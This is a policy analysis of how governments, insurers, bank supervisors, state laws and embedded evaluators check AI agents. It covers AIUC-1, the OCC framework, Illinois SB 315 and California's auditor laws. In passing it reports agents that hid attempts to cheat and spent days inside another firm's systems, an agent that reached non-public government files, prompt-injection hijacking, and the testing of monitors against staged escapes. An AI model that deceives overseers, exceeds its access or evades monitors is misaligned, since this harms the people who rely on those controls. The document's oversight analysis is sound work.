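The ITU security group covers identity, monitoring, audit records and ways to suspend an agent. The focus group, backed by 54 governments, works on trust and identity for people and agents. Biometric Update reports that one of the focus group's main aims is to avoid repeating the experience of digital credentials, which still work poorly across borders. An agreed format could help a Kenyan bank verify a Singaporean company's payment agent, but it would not help the bank detect that the agent had been hijacked.

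Poorer countries are better represented at the ITU than in most discussions of frontier AI. At the security group's June meeting, 29 of the 42 national delegations came from World Bank client countries. By contrast, nine participants designed and ran the joint tests, and Kenya was the only one from Africa.

The importer could also use ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, to organise responsibilities like those in Singapore's framework, but the standard doesn't measure how well an agent resists fraud.

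Companies are writing their own rules for agents that buy things. IMDA lists payment or shopping protocols from OpenAI, Google and Alipay, the Chinese payment service, and recommends using a standard protocol for financial transactions where one applies. A supplier that sells to customers of all three may have to support three protocols. Through such protocols, Chinese companies help shape how agents work across borders even when their government stays out of a political agreement. Singapore's framework also includes a case study from Tencent on when its coding agent must ask for approval.

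#### The Call for Control

China and the United States did not sign the Call for Control of September 2026. Its signatories include the leaders of Canada, Australia, Germany and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. All but Germany also took part in the joint tests, so they have some experience of the work that mandatory testing would require. The same month, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics portal, though a review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data.

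Besides testing before deployment, the signatories want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, support verification and bring states together when an AI system crosses a capability threshold. Signing doesn't bind developers, so each government would still have to turn these requests into law. Governments could also set conditions for selling agents in their own markets, which would affect American and Chinese developers too.

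#### Singapore's proposed convention

Five days after the Call, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He cited the ITU as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to start negotiations. The Assembly plans an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, ahead of a global dialogue on AI governance in May 2027.

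Negotiators would have to settle whether countries must recognise each other's evaluations and whether an international body could enforce anything itself. Balakrishnan acknowledges that countries don't trust one another, and wants to begin with scientific cooperation on comparable tests and with cross-border incident reporting. That order makes sense because governments that distrust each other need measurements they can check. IAEA inspectors can provide these for nuclear material by weighing and sampling it with agreed methods. For agents, governments would first have to show that two laboratories can test the same system and get similar results.

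## AIUC-1 and the US bank supervisor's framework

Governments are still finding out whether they can rely on one another's tests of agents. Meanwhile, companies that want to deploy agents need some other assurance. Two American documents provide it. AIUC-1 is a private standard whose certificate can help a company get insurance for its agents. The other is a guide that a federal agency gave its bank examiners in November 2026.

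### What AIUC-1 covers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Its founders are Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*, an Italian news article. AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the research nonprofit MITRE and the industry body Cloud Security Alliance. It also consulted a consortium of security chiefs. The consortium's members include Salesforce, Oracle and JP Morgan, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to it. These companies know buyers' concerns, but some also sell agents.

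AIUC-1 has more than 50 safeguards in six domains. An assessor can check some of them by running the agent, but has to judge others from documents, records and interviews.

| Domain | What a simulation can check | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Whether the agent leaks a customer's details | Whether the company trains models on customers' data without permission |
| Security | Whether attackers can manipulate the agent | Who has access to its settings |
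| Safety | Whether it takes harmful actions | Whether people review risky cases |
| Reliability | Whether it invents facts or mishandles errors | How the company recovers from a failure |
| Accountability | Whether its actions leave a log | Whether staff can carry out the incident plan |
| Society | Whether it helps with catastrophic misuse | The company's policy on such misuse |

### One requirement, from text to certificate

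AIUC-1 calls for safeguards against prompt injection, the usual industry term for planting hidden instructions that hijack an agent. The Cloud Security Alliance lists these safeguards under security, along with adversarial testing, access controls and monitoring. A questionnaire about the agent's capabilities helps determine which requirements apply. An agent that reads customers' emails would presumably need the prompt injection safeguards.

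AIUC then runs the agent through simulated attacks. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports more than 5,000 simulations across the six domains, modelled on documented failures of real AI systems. AI runs and analyses the tests, and people make the final check. Meanwhile, an outside auditor collects evidence about the company's controls. If the results are satisfactory, AIUC issues a one-year certificate and repeats the tests every quarter.

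If 800 of the simulations are prompt injections and the agent resists them all, its failure rate on such attacks is probably below 0.4%, by the calculation used earlier for misused cards. But simulations based on past failures could miss an attack written for this agent, the kind that worked best in NIST's hijacking experiments. AIUC also advertises how many simulations it runs rather than what failure rate it accepts, so a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone how close the agent came to failing.

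A certified product can also behave differently for each customer. ElevenLabs, the first company to use AIUC-1-backed insurance for voice agents, provides the technology for more than three million such agents. A customer could connect one to a refund system that AIUC never tested.

### A standard that changes every quarter

AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter, so it can make 12 revisions in the time ISO allots to one project. The revision for the first quarter of 2026 changed 26 requirements, according to the *AIUC-1* page on ai-era.pages.dev, an anonymous wiki. The next revision focused on agents' permissions, outside suppliers and the security of the Model Context Protocol.

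At this pace, AIUC can respond to a new attack soon after it appears. But two certificates from the same year may cover different requirements, so a buyer needs to ask which version of the standard each agent passed.

Fast revision also makes it easier to tailor a standard to a customer. The January 2026 revision introduced controls for voice agents, according to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from Mindgard, which sells AI security testing. ElevenLabs announced its certificate the following month. AIUC may have been responding quickly to a new market, and voice agents probably do need their own controls. But when one company can rewrite the requirements shortly before it assesses a customer, outsiders have to trust that it didn't tailor the requirements to that customer.

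### Who checks the agents, and who checks AIUC

Schellman, an American audit firm, became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). Under their agreement, AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects audit evidence, writes a report and offers guidance on certification. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar role for the British standards body, which audits policies and operational controls. In October AIUC also partnered with the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, to offer an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

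AIUC therefore writes the standard, tests the agents and decides who passes. The outside auditors mostly check the rest of the evidence, and Schellman also advises the companies it audits. Other participants have overlapping interests too. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, received a certificate for its agents in May. Its platform supports AIUC-1 audits, so it benefits from the standard both as a certificate holder and as a supplier to auditors of other holders.

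Much of the published praise for AIUC-1 comes from companies that hold the certificate, audit for it or sell related services. One of the few independent comments, arc42's *AIUC-1* entry on a software quality site, cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by a single small company.

### How insurance could reward safer agents

The economic argument for AIUC-1 is that an insurer can charge less for a safer agent if a credible standard shows which agents are safer. A simple premium is

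premium = p × L × (1 + m)

where p is the chance of a loss in a year, L is its size, and m is the insurer's margin for costs and profit.

Suppose two retailers each use an agent that might make a $200,000 mistake. The chance is 10% a year for the first agent and 4% for the second. With a 30% margin, the premiums should be $26,000 and $10,400. But if the insurer can't tell the agents apart and covers equal numbers of each, it has to charge everyone $18,200. The safer retailer is overpaying and may cancel its policy. As safer customers leave, the average risk rises and so does the premium, a problem known as adverse selection.

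A test that separated the two agents perfectly would solve this. The first retailer could then save $15,600 a year by making its agent as safe as the other, so it would also have a reason to improve without a regulator telling it how.

The reward depends on how well the test separates safer agents from riskier ones. Suppose all the safer agents pass, but so do 30% of the riskier ones. The premium for certified agents then rises to $14,000, and the retailers whose riskier agents passed get a $12,000 discount without making those agents any safer.

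*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the theory has worked before. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. In medicine, the Closed Claims Project used pooled malpractice claims to improve practices, which helped reduce deaths sharply while insurance became more widely available.

Many of the paper's 37 authors have a stake in its conclusions. Four work for AIUC, including its two founders and Trout, the corresponding author. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the broker Aon. The authors also include academics and staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, and everyone except Trout may disagree with parts of the report. Still, much of what the paper says about the market is unflattering to insurers. Most of the risk from agents currently falls under ordinary policies that neither mention it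 nor charge for it. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, think their customers manage AI risk adequately, although only one in five businesses surveyed report mature governance of autonomous agents.

### Where the incentive fails

Insurers usually start with limited cover and expand it as they collect claims. Trout and colleagues think agents change too fast for this. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in the year an insurer spends collecting data. They suggest using safety and performance test results in place of some of the missing claims history, and building a shared incident database.

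Faulty tests do more financial harm when insurers use the results to set premiums. Any developer whose premium depends on a score can save money by training its agent to do well on the test, and SWE-bench shows how misleading a well-known score can become. Insurance claims would eventually expose a bad test, but perhaps only after insurers had mispriced policies for a few years.

The auditors must also be willing to fail a paying customer. The founders of Underwriters Laboratories had to pay for fires that its standards failed to prevent. AIUC is in a different position if it earns money from certificates while other insurers pay the claims. Those insurers have a reason to insist on strict tests, which is some protection, but a company that sells certificates also wants its customers to pass. Trout and colleagues recommend accreditation programmes for outside auditors, which would help more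 if they also covered the technical tests.

Another condition is that losses mustn't all arrive together. An insurer covering 1,000 retailers like the safer one above would collect $10.4 million a year and expect to pay $8 million. If the mistakes are independent, claims will stay below about $10.4 million in nearly all years. But if 300 of the retailers use the same model, and a bad update causes the same $200,000 mistake at all of them, the insurer will owe $60 million, almost six years of premiums.

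This worry is realistic because three model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. That keeps insurers solvent but leaves companies without cover for one of the ways an agent could do the most damage.

Insurance gives companies less incentive to prevent catastrophes than to prevent smaller losses. A few thousand simulations can't measure how often a one-in-a-million failure occurs. A company with $50 million in assets can't pay $100 billion in damages, so it has little financial reason to insure against them, however likely they are. Trout and colleagues accept that ordinary policies can't cover loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, or biological and nuclear disasters. They propose a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules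 and government backing. AIUC-1's society domain addresses catastrophic misuse, but the premium gives a company little reason to do more than the minimum about those risks.

### A guide for bank examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and federal savings associations in the United States. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, introduces a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems. It has 16 components, grouped into six pillars:

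- purpose, meaning what the agent may do;
- risk, or what happens if it does something wrong;
- controls that prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions;
- oversight, including who is accountable;
- resilience, or the bank's ability to contain and repair a failure;
- assurance, the evidence that the controls still work.

The OCC ties the strength of a bank's controls to the possible consequences of a failure, not to how advanced the technology is. It points out that a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Singapore's guidance for deployers follows much the same approach.

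Examiners can sort each use into one of four illustrative tiers, summarised here from *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Tier | Profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy; high impact; hard to reverse | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions |
| 2. High | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions while a person monitors it | Customer messages initiated by an agent, AI-assisted underwriting |
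| 3. Moderate | Supports decisions that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries for credit memos, assisted research |
| 4. Low | No direct action and no exposure to customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools |

The tiers depend on seven factors, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Examiners can consider consequences, reversibility, impact, autonomy, how sensitive the data is, whether the bank can explain the output, and where the system came from. The framework has no formula for combining them.

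### A customer-service agent and a payment agent

Suppose a bank has an agent that books appointments and answers customers' questions about their accounts, but can't waive fees or issue refunds. Tier 2 seems right, because the agent communicates directly with customers and a wrong answer can cost them money. If it only drafted replies for an employee to approve, it might fall into Tier 3, although its access to account data would count against that. Permission to issue refunds would push it towards Tier 1, even if the model stayed the same.

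The main danger is that this agent will confidently misstate a fee or an interest rate. The OCC suggests limiting what an agent can state automatically and verifying its answers in higher-impact cases. After a mistake, a bank may need to identify every affected customer, assess the harm to each and check that it has remedied that harm, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

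The same bank's payment agent chooses when to pay suppliers and sends the money itself. It belongs in Tier 1, since the OCC gives an autonomous payment agent as an example of that tier. Having an employee approve each payment could justify a lower tier, but only if the employee has the time, information and authority to refuse. The OCC warns against reducing this role to "a nominal click", and an employee who approves 600 payments in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each.

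The bank should also write the payment agent's limits in terms it can test, such as which accounts the agent may read and the largest payment it may send. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), another law firm's commentary, quotes the principle that activity outside an agent's approved purpose may be a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. This principle goes beyond most benchmarks. An agent that pays the right supplier after reading the staff payroll file would pass a test that checks only the outcome, but could fail one that examines the steps it took.

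The OCC mentions adversarial tests, red-teaming and using AI models as judges as testing methods, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The OCC also recognises that a single validation before launch may not be enough for a system whose behaviour varies or whose supplier updates it. But the framework contains no prescriptive requirements, so the bank still decides how many tests to run and how many failures to accept.

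An agent can appear to be working normally to the bank's IT department while it makes bad payments. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* lists suitable safeguards, including limits on how fast the agent can act, fallback procedures, and circuit breakers that stop it automatically when something looks wrong.

### Guidance with a regulator behind it

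The framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. But existing law still applies, so a bank that misstates a fee can break consumer protection law whether an employee or an agent made the mistake.

An examiner's main formal tool for a serious weakness is a "matter requiring attention", an instruction to the bank to correct it. Under rules that took effect two days before the framework came out, examiners can issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets certain tests of financial risk. Departing from the framework isn't enough, so if a bank never tested its payment agent against hijacking, the examiner would have to show that the omission meets one of those standards.

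Banks may follow the framework anyway, because they know what examiners are likely to ask. An opinion article in American Banker notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that earlier bank guidance on models was legally a rule, even though it was labeled guidance. The new standards for formal findings weaken the comparison with that earlier guidance. Still, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking about vendors and kill switches in routine examinations.

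### What each could catch

The two documents would help with different failures at the bank.

| Failure | AIUC-1 | OCC framework |
|---|---|---|
| The service agent invents a fee | Simulations could reveal the tendency, but may not use this bank's fees | Examiners can ask about verification and compensation |
| A hidden instruction hijacks the payment agent | Quarterly attacks could find a known weakness | Examiners can ask whether the bank tested for it and limited permissions |
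| The bank gives an agent new powers | A test of the supplier's product could miss it | Examiners can compare logs with the approved purpose |
| An employee approves payments without reading them | An audit might find it, but a simulation wouldn't | Examiners can check workloads and rejection records |
| A faulty model affects many banks | Certificates cover one product at a time | Examiners visit many banks and could notice shared suppliers |

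AIUC-1 is better at finding weaknesses in an agent because testers attack the agent, while the OCC's examiners are better placed to find weaknesses in how a bank uses it. But examiners can only look at a sample of what a large bank does, and they may visit after customers have lost money.

AIUC revises its standard on a fixed schedule. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and plans regular updates in response to feedback, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), but it hasn't committed to a timetable. The agency can move quickly. It used AI to help prepare the framework, with a person reviewing and approving the text. But it has been slow to update earlier guidance. In April 2026, the OCC (2026) and two other agencies replaced model guidance from 2011 and rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.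 The replacement excluded generative and agentic AI, so OCC examiners had no dedicated guide to agents for another seven months.

Trout and colleagues want governments to recognise effective private standards in their guidance or purchasing rules. A bank examiner could then accept a current AIUC-1 certificate as evidence that a supplier had tested its agent, and the evidence would be only a few months old. But every quarter, AIUC could also change what counts as good evidence for a bank. Before relying on the certificate, the OCC would need to see the failure rates AIUC accepts and have someone with no stake in the certificates repeat some of the tests.

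## Outside checks in Illinois, California and Washington

The companies that develop the most capable AI models still largely choose who checks them, whereas federal examiners can inspect a national bank without an invitation. Illinois will require yearly audits of these AI developers from 2028. California has written rules for auditors but doesn't require any company to hire one, and the federal government relies on companies' promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let outside evaluators examine their internal work, on terms the companies negotiate.

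### A yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, but only Illinois requires those developers to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A commentary by the law firm Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), treats the audit as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification.

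The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as those that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and, counting affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that only puts a harness around someone else's model is exempt, however powerful the tools it gives the agent.

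The Act addresses catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model counts as contributing if it gives expert help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. An agent that misuses one traveller's credit card falls far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

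From January 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's capability thresholds and safeguards, and how it protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents, and manages the risks of using models inside the company. An outside auditor checks every year whether the developer has complied with these rules, including its own framework.

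The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, though it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid copying or even note-taking.

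In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also seem entitled only to a redacted version.

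In Illinois, a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Publishing a damning audit report might well cost such a company more than the Illinois penalty.

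Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. But the definition is so narrow that it might not cover an event like the Hugging Face breach, which is plainly a control incident under the NIST practices. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to get around controls counts only if the model does it outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July agents did conceal their attempts to cheat, so the state could argue that this clause applies, but the company could argue that three days inside another firm's systems don't show a risk of 50 deaths.

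The audit duty starts almost 18 months after the signing of the Act. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow about 22-fold in that time, and the first reports will come even later.

### Rules for auditors in California

California's legislature has regulated the people who do audits, in two laws that took their final form on 9 September 2026.

The first, Assembly Bill 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may then sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so an evaluator that only measures what a model can do would probably not have to register.

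A registered auditor must tell the state which standards it applies and its basis for claiming that its methods are accurate. It can't audit its own work, or a company with which it has a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months can't take part. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law only bars individuals from seeking one while they work on the audit. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards.

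In California, the auditor's report has to list its limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. This is a better rule than the one in Illinois, where the report must describe the methods and the information reviewed but not what was missing. But the California report goes to the company, which has no duty under this law to publish it.

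The second law, Senate Bill 813, creates a more select category called independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for them by January 2028. These organisations must show expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing how to measure them. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency.

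Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the law is explicitly voluntary for developers. The office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a flexible framework and the first law of its kind in the country. Developers therefore need another reason to pay for verification, and the first AI version of the bill offered a strong one by making certification a defence against liability when a model caused injury or damage. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That is fairer to injured people, who won't lose automatically because an auditor missed something, but it gives developers much less reason to take part.

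The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative told a committee that there were no objective standards for judging auditors, so a registry would encourage audits of inconsistent quality and create distrust. The final text partly reflects this objection, requiring auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed accounting rules, but most of the equivalent rules for AI agents don't exist yet. This weakens supporters' comparison of AI audits with audited financial statements.

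### Federal promises

The federal government's oldest arrangement is a set of voluntary agreements that let NIST's center test models before release. The center signed the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. A voluntary federal framework for testing models' hacking abilities followed in August 2026. The government can learn things this way that no outsider knows, but developers have no legal duty to act on the results. While the center's assessments of models remain unpublished, the public can't use them to judge whether a developer has kept its commitments.

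On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In principle these complement each other, because staff operate the controls, the auditor checks them, and directors who don't run the project hear about failures. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

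The accord also encourages companies to partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An auditor typically checks whether a company followed its rules, while an evaluator tests what a model can do and how it behaves. A company could therefore plausibly claim to have met this part of the accord by hiring an accounting firm to review its paperwork, even if no one outside the company had run the model.

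Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to its own Act, and developers can then comply with that instead. A developer that chose this option and broke the federal rules would be violating Illinois law, even if those rules were voluntary everywhere else. But the federal document has to require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois, so the accord would probably not qualify.

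### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, as the first step in a wider plan to slow AI development. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access like an employee's, so they can follow a model through training instead of testing a finished version for a few days.

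Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. A month after the pledge, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six-person team has company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

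Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they can publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | Findings without approval, but with redactions they can dispute publicly | None named in October |
| 3 | About as much as an employee | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

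SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. If SecureBio found a serious flaw, it would need Anthropic's permission to tell anyone. Readers who see that a company has "independent evaluators" therefore need to know which tier those evaluators are in.

METR is in a much stronger position, but Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the content. As the redactions in METR's November study of Anthropic show, readers can find out that something is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it implies.

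On 16 November, about two months after Altman promised employee-level access, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of that promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access.

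Outside evaluators also depend on staff to tell them where to look, and the new laws don't fully protect those conversations. The Illinois Act protects safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to outside auditors. A dispute at OpenAI in October raised this problem. The company dismissed three employees for, in its words, violating policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this.

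### What an auditor needs to reach a conclusion

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing the final version also can't show whether the company's monitors cover every agent it runs internally, or how staff respond to alarms. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

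Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific claims that a developer makes about safety. This is close to the idea of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. (Apollo has an interest in this, since it does such work for OpenAI.)

Suppose a developer claims that its monitors detect at least 99% of attempts by agents to leave their test environment. To check this, an auditor would need the following:

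| Need | What the auditor does with it | Position under the Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its harness | Runs the same agent that the company runs | No explicit right to run a model, only to necessary "materials" |
| Reduced safeguards | Gets the agent to attempt escapes it would normally refuse to try | Not mentioned |
| Logs | Looks for real escapes that the monitors missed | Probably included, but the developer can forbid copying |
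| Time | Stages enough escapes and reads enough logs | No minimum length |
| Freedom to publish | States whether the claim held up | The developer publishes the report with redactions |

The time available limits what the auditor can conclude. By the calculation used earlier for misused cards, catching all of 300 staged escapes would support the 99% claim. If the auditor has time for only 30, catching them all would still be compatible with a miss rate of almost 10%, so the claim would remain unproven. METR had ten business days for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, which is enough to support some claims about one model but not to review how a whole company operates.

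Staged escapes also have to resemble the ones a real agent would invent, so the logs matter even when the test goes perfectly. They might show an agent escaping by a route that neither the auditor nor the monitor's builders had thought of.

### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Illinois and California both ban payments that depend on the result, but in Illinois the developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it after a bad report.

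Accenture's relationship with Anthropic is a good test of the independence rules. The two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Illinois bans auditors only from having a "financial interest", which the Act doesn't define, so it is unclear whether a joint business group would disqualify an auditor. California's rule expressly covers business relationships that could impair independence.

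Nonprofits can avoid fees and still depend on AI companies in other ways. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI provided that access free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The model came from the same family as the agents METR was investigating. NIST and its partner agencies later advised checking such findings with a model from a different family, which would have cost someone other than OpenAI a similar amount.

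Supporters of letting developers choose and pay their auditors usually reply that companies have always paid their financial auditors, and that the alternative in 2026 is often no outside check at all. But developers could also fund audits without choosing the auditors. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its Act. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself, though the current law doesn't provide for this.

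### A shortage of people

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of the METR team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators with the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and Krell replied that those banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established process. Banks also can't choose their examiners. Anthropic itself admits the comparison is imperfect, according to the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* from Clubic.

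The same few organisations keep appearing as outside reviewers. METR works inside Anthropic, has an agreement with OpenAI, and has investigated incidents at both. A mistake in its method could affect the reviews of two leading developers. Illinois will add to the demand for auditors in 2028, when every large developer must find one. The competence rule is loose enough for a general audit firm to qualify by contracting with a few specialists. That would ease the shortage, but the audits might be strong on paperwork and weak on testing.

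Auditing specific claims would help, because six people can't read everything but can thoroughly check a few important claims about monitoring. But they would have to choose the claims themselves, or the company could direct them to the areas where it does well.

### Keeping secrets

A full audit report might include details that attackers could use, such as how an agent escaped and which safeguards failed, and details of how the company trains its models that competitors would want. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, though Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

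Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic, it generally tries to share such details when an assessment needs them. METR's team is also kept separate from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. California removed a confidentiality rule from AB 1405 before passing it, so contracts and professional codes will have to protect secrets there. However, a lapse in cybersecurity is one of the grounds the state must consider for suspending a verification organisation.

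These measures are a reasonable answer to the fear of leaks, which is a much stronger reason to limit what the public sees than what the auditor sees. Redactions do less damage if the auditor has read the full text and can state publicly whether the missing parts would change the conclusion. METR asked for much of this the day before Anthropic's announcement, proposing private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

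### Marking a company against its own policy

An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer does what its framework says. Suppose one developer promises to shut down any agent within ten minutes of its leaving the test environment, and another promises only to "respond appropriately". If both take an hour, the auditor must report a deviation by the first but can hardly criticise the second. The developer with the more precise promise looks worse and risks a penalty for the same delay, which gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

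The audit would still be useful, because a company that ignores its own safety policy is dangerous and outsiders currently have few ways to find out. Frameworks are public, so customers and journalists can see which ones are vague. A developer must justify any material change within 30 days, and the Act bans materially false statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

But these provisions don't set a minimum level of safety for the auditor to check. National and international standards could supply one, because each framework must describe how the developer incorporates them. At present, those standards offer auditors little on agents. NIST has no finished test for hijacking, and the EU's draft standard on risk management lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable. If better standards exist by 2028, Illinois auditors could ask why a developer hadn't adopted them,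 and the audits would become stricter without any change in the law.

California nearly addressed the problem directly. An earlier draft of SB 813, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have allowed audits to measure a system against an "advanced safety standard" as well as state law, and given a new commission a role in setting standards. Legislators removed both the commission and the advanced standards. The verification organisations that remain can assess risk itself rather than compliance with a company's promises, but only for developers that ask them to.

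## OpenAI's proposal to limit capability until monitoring improves

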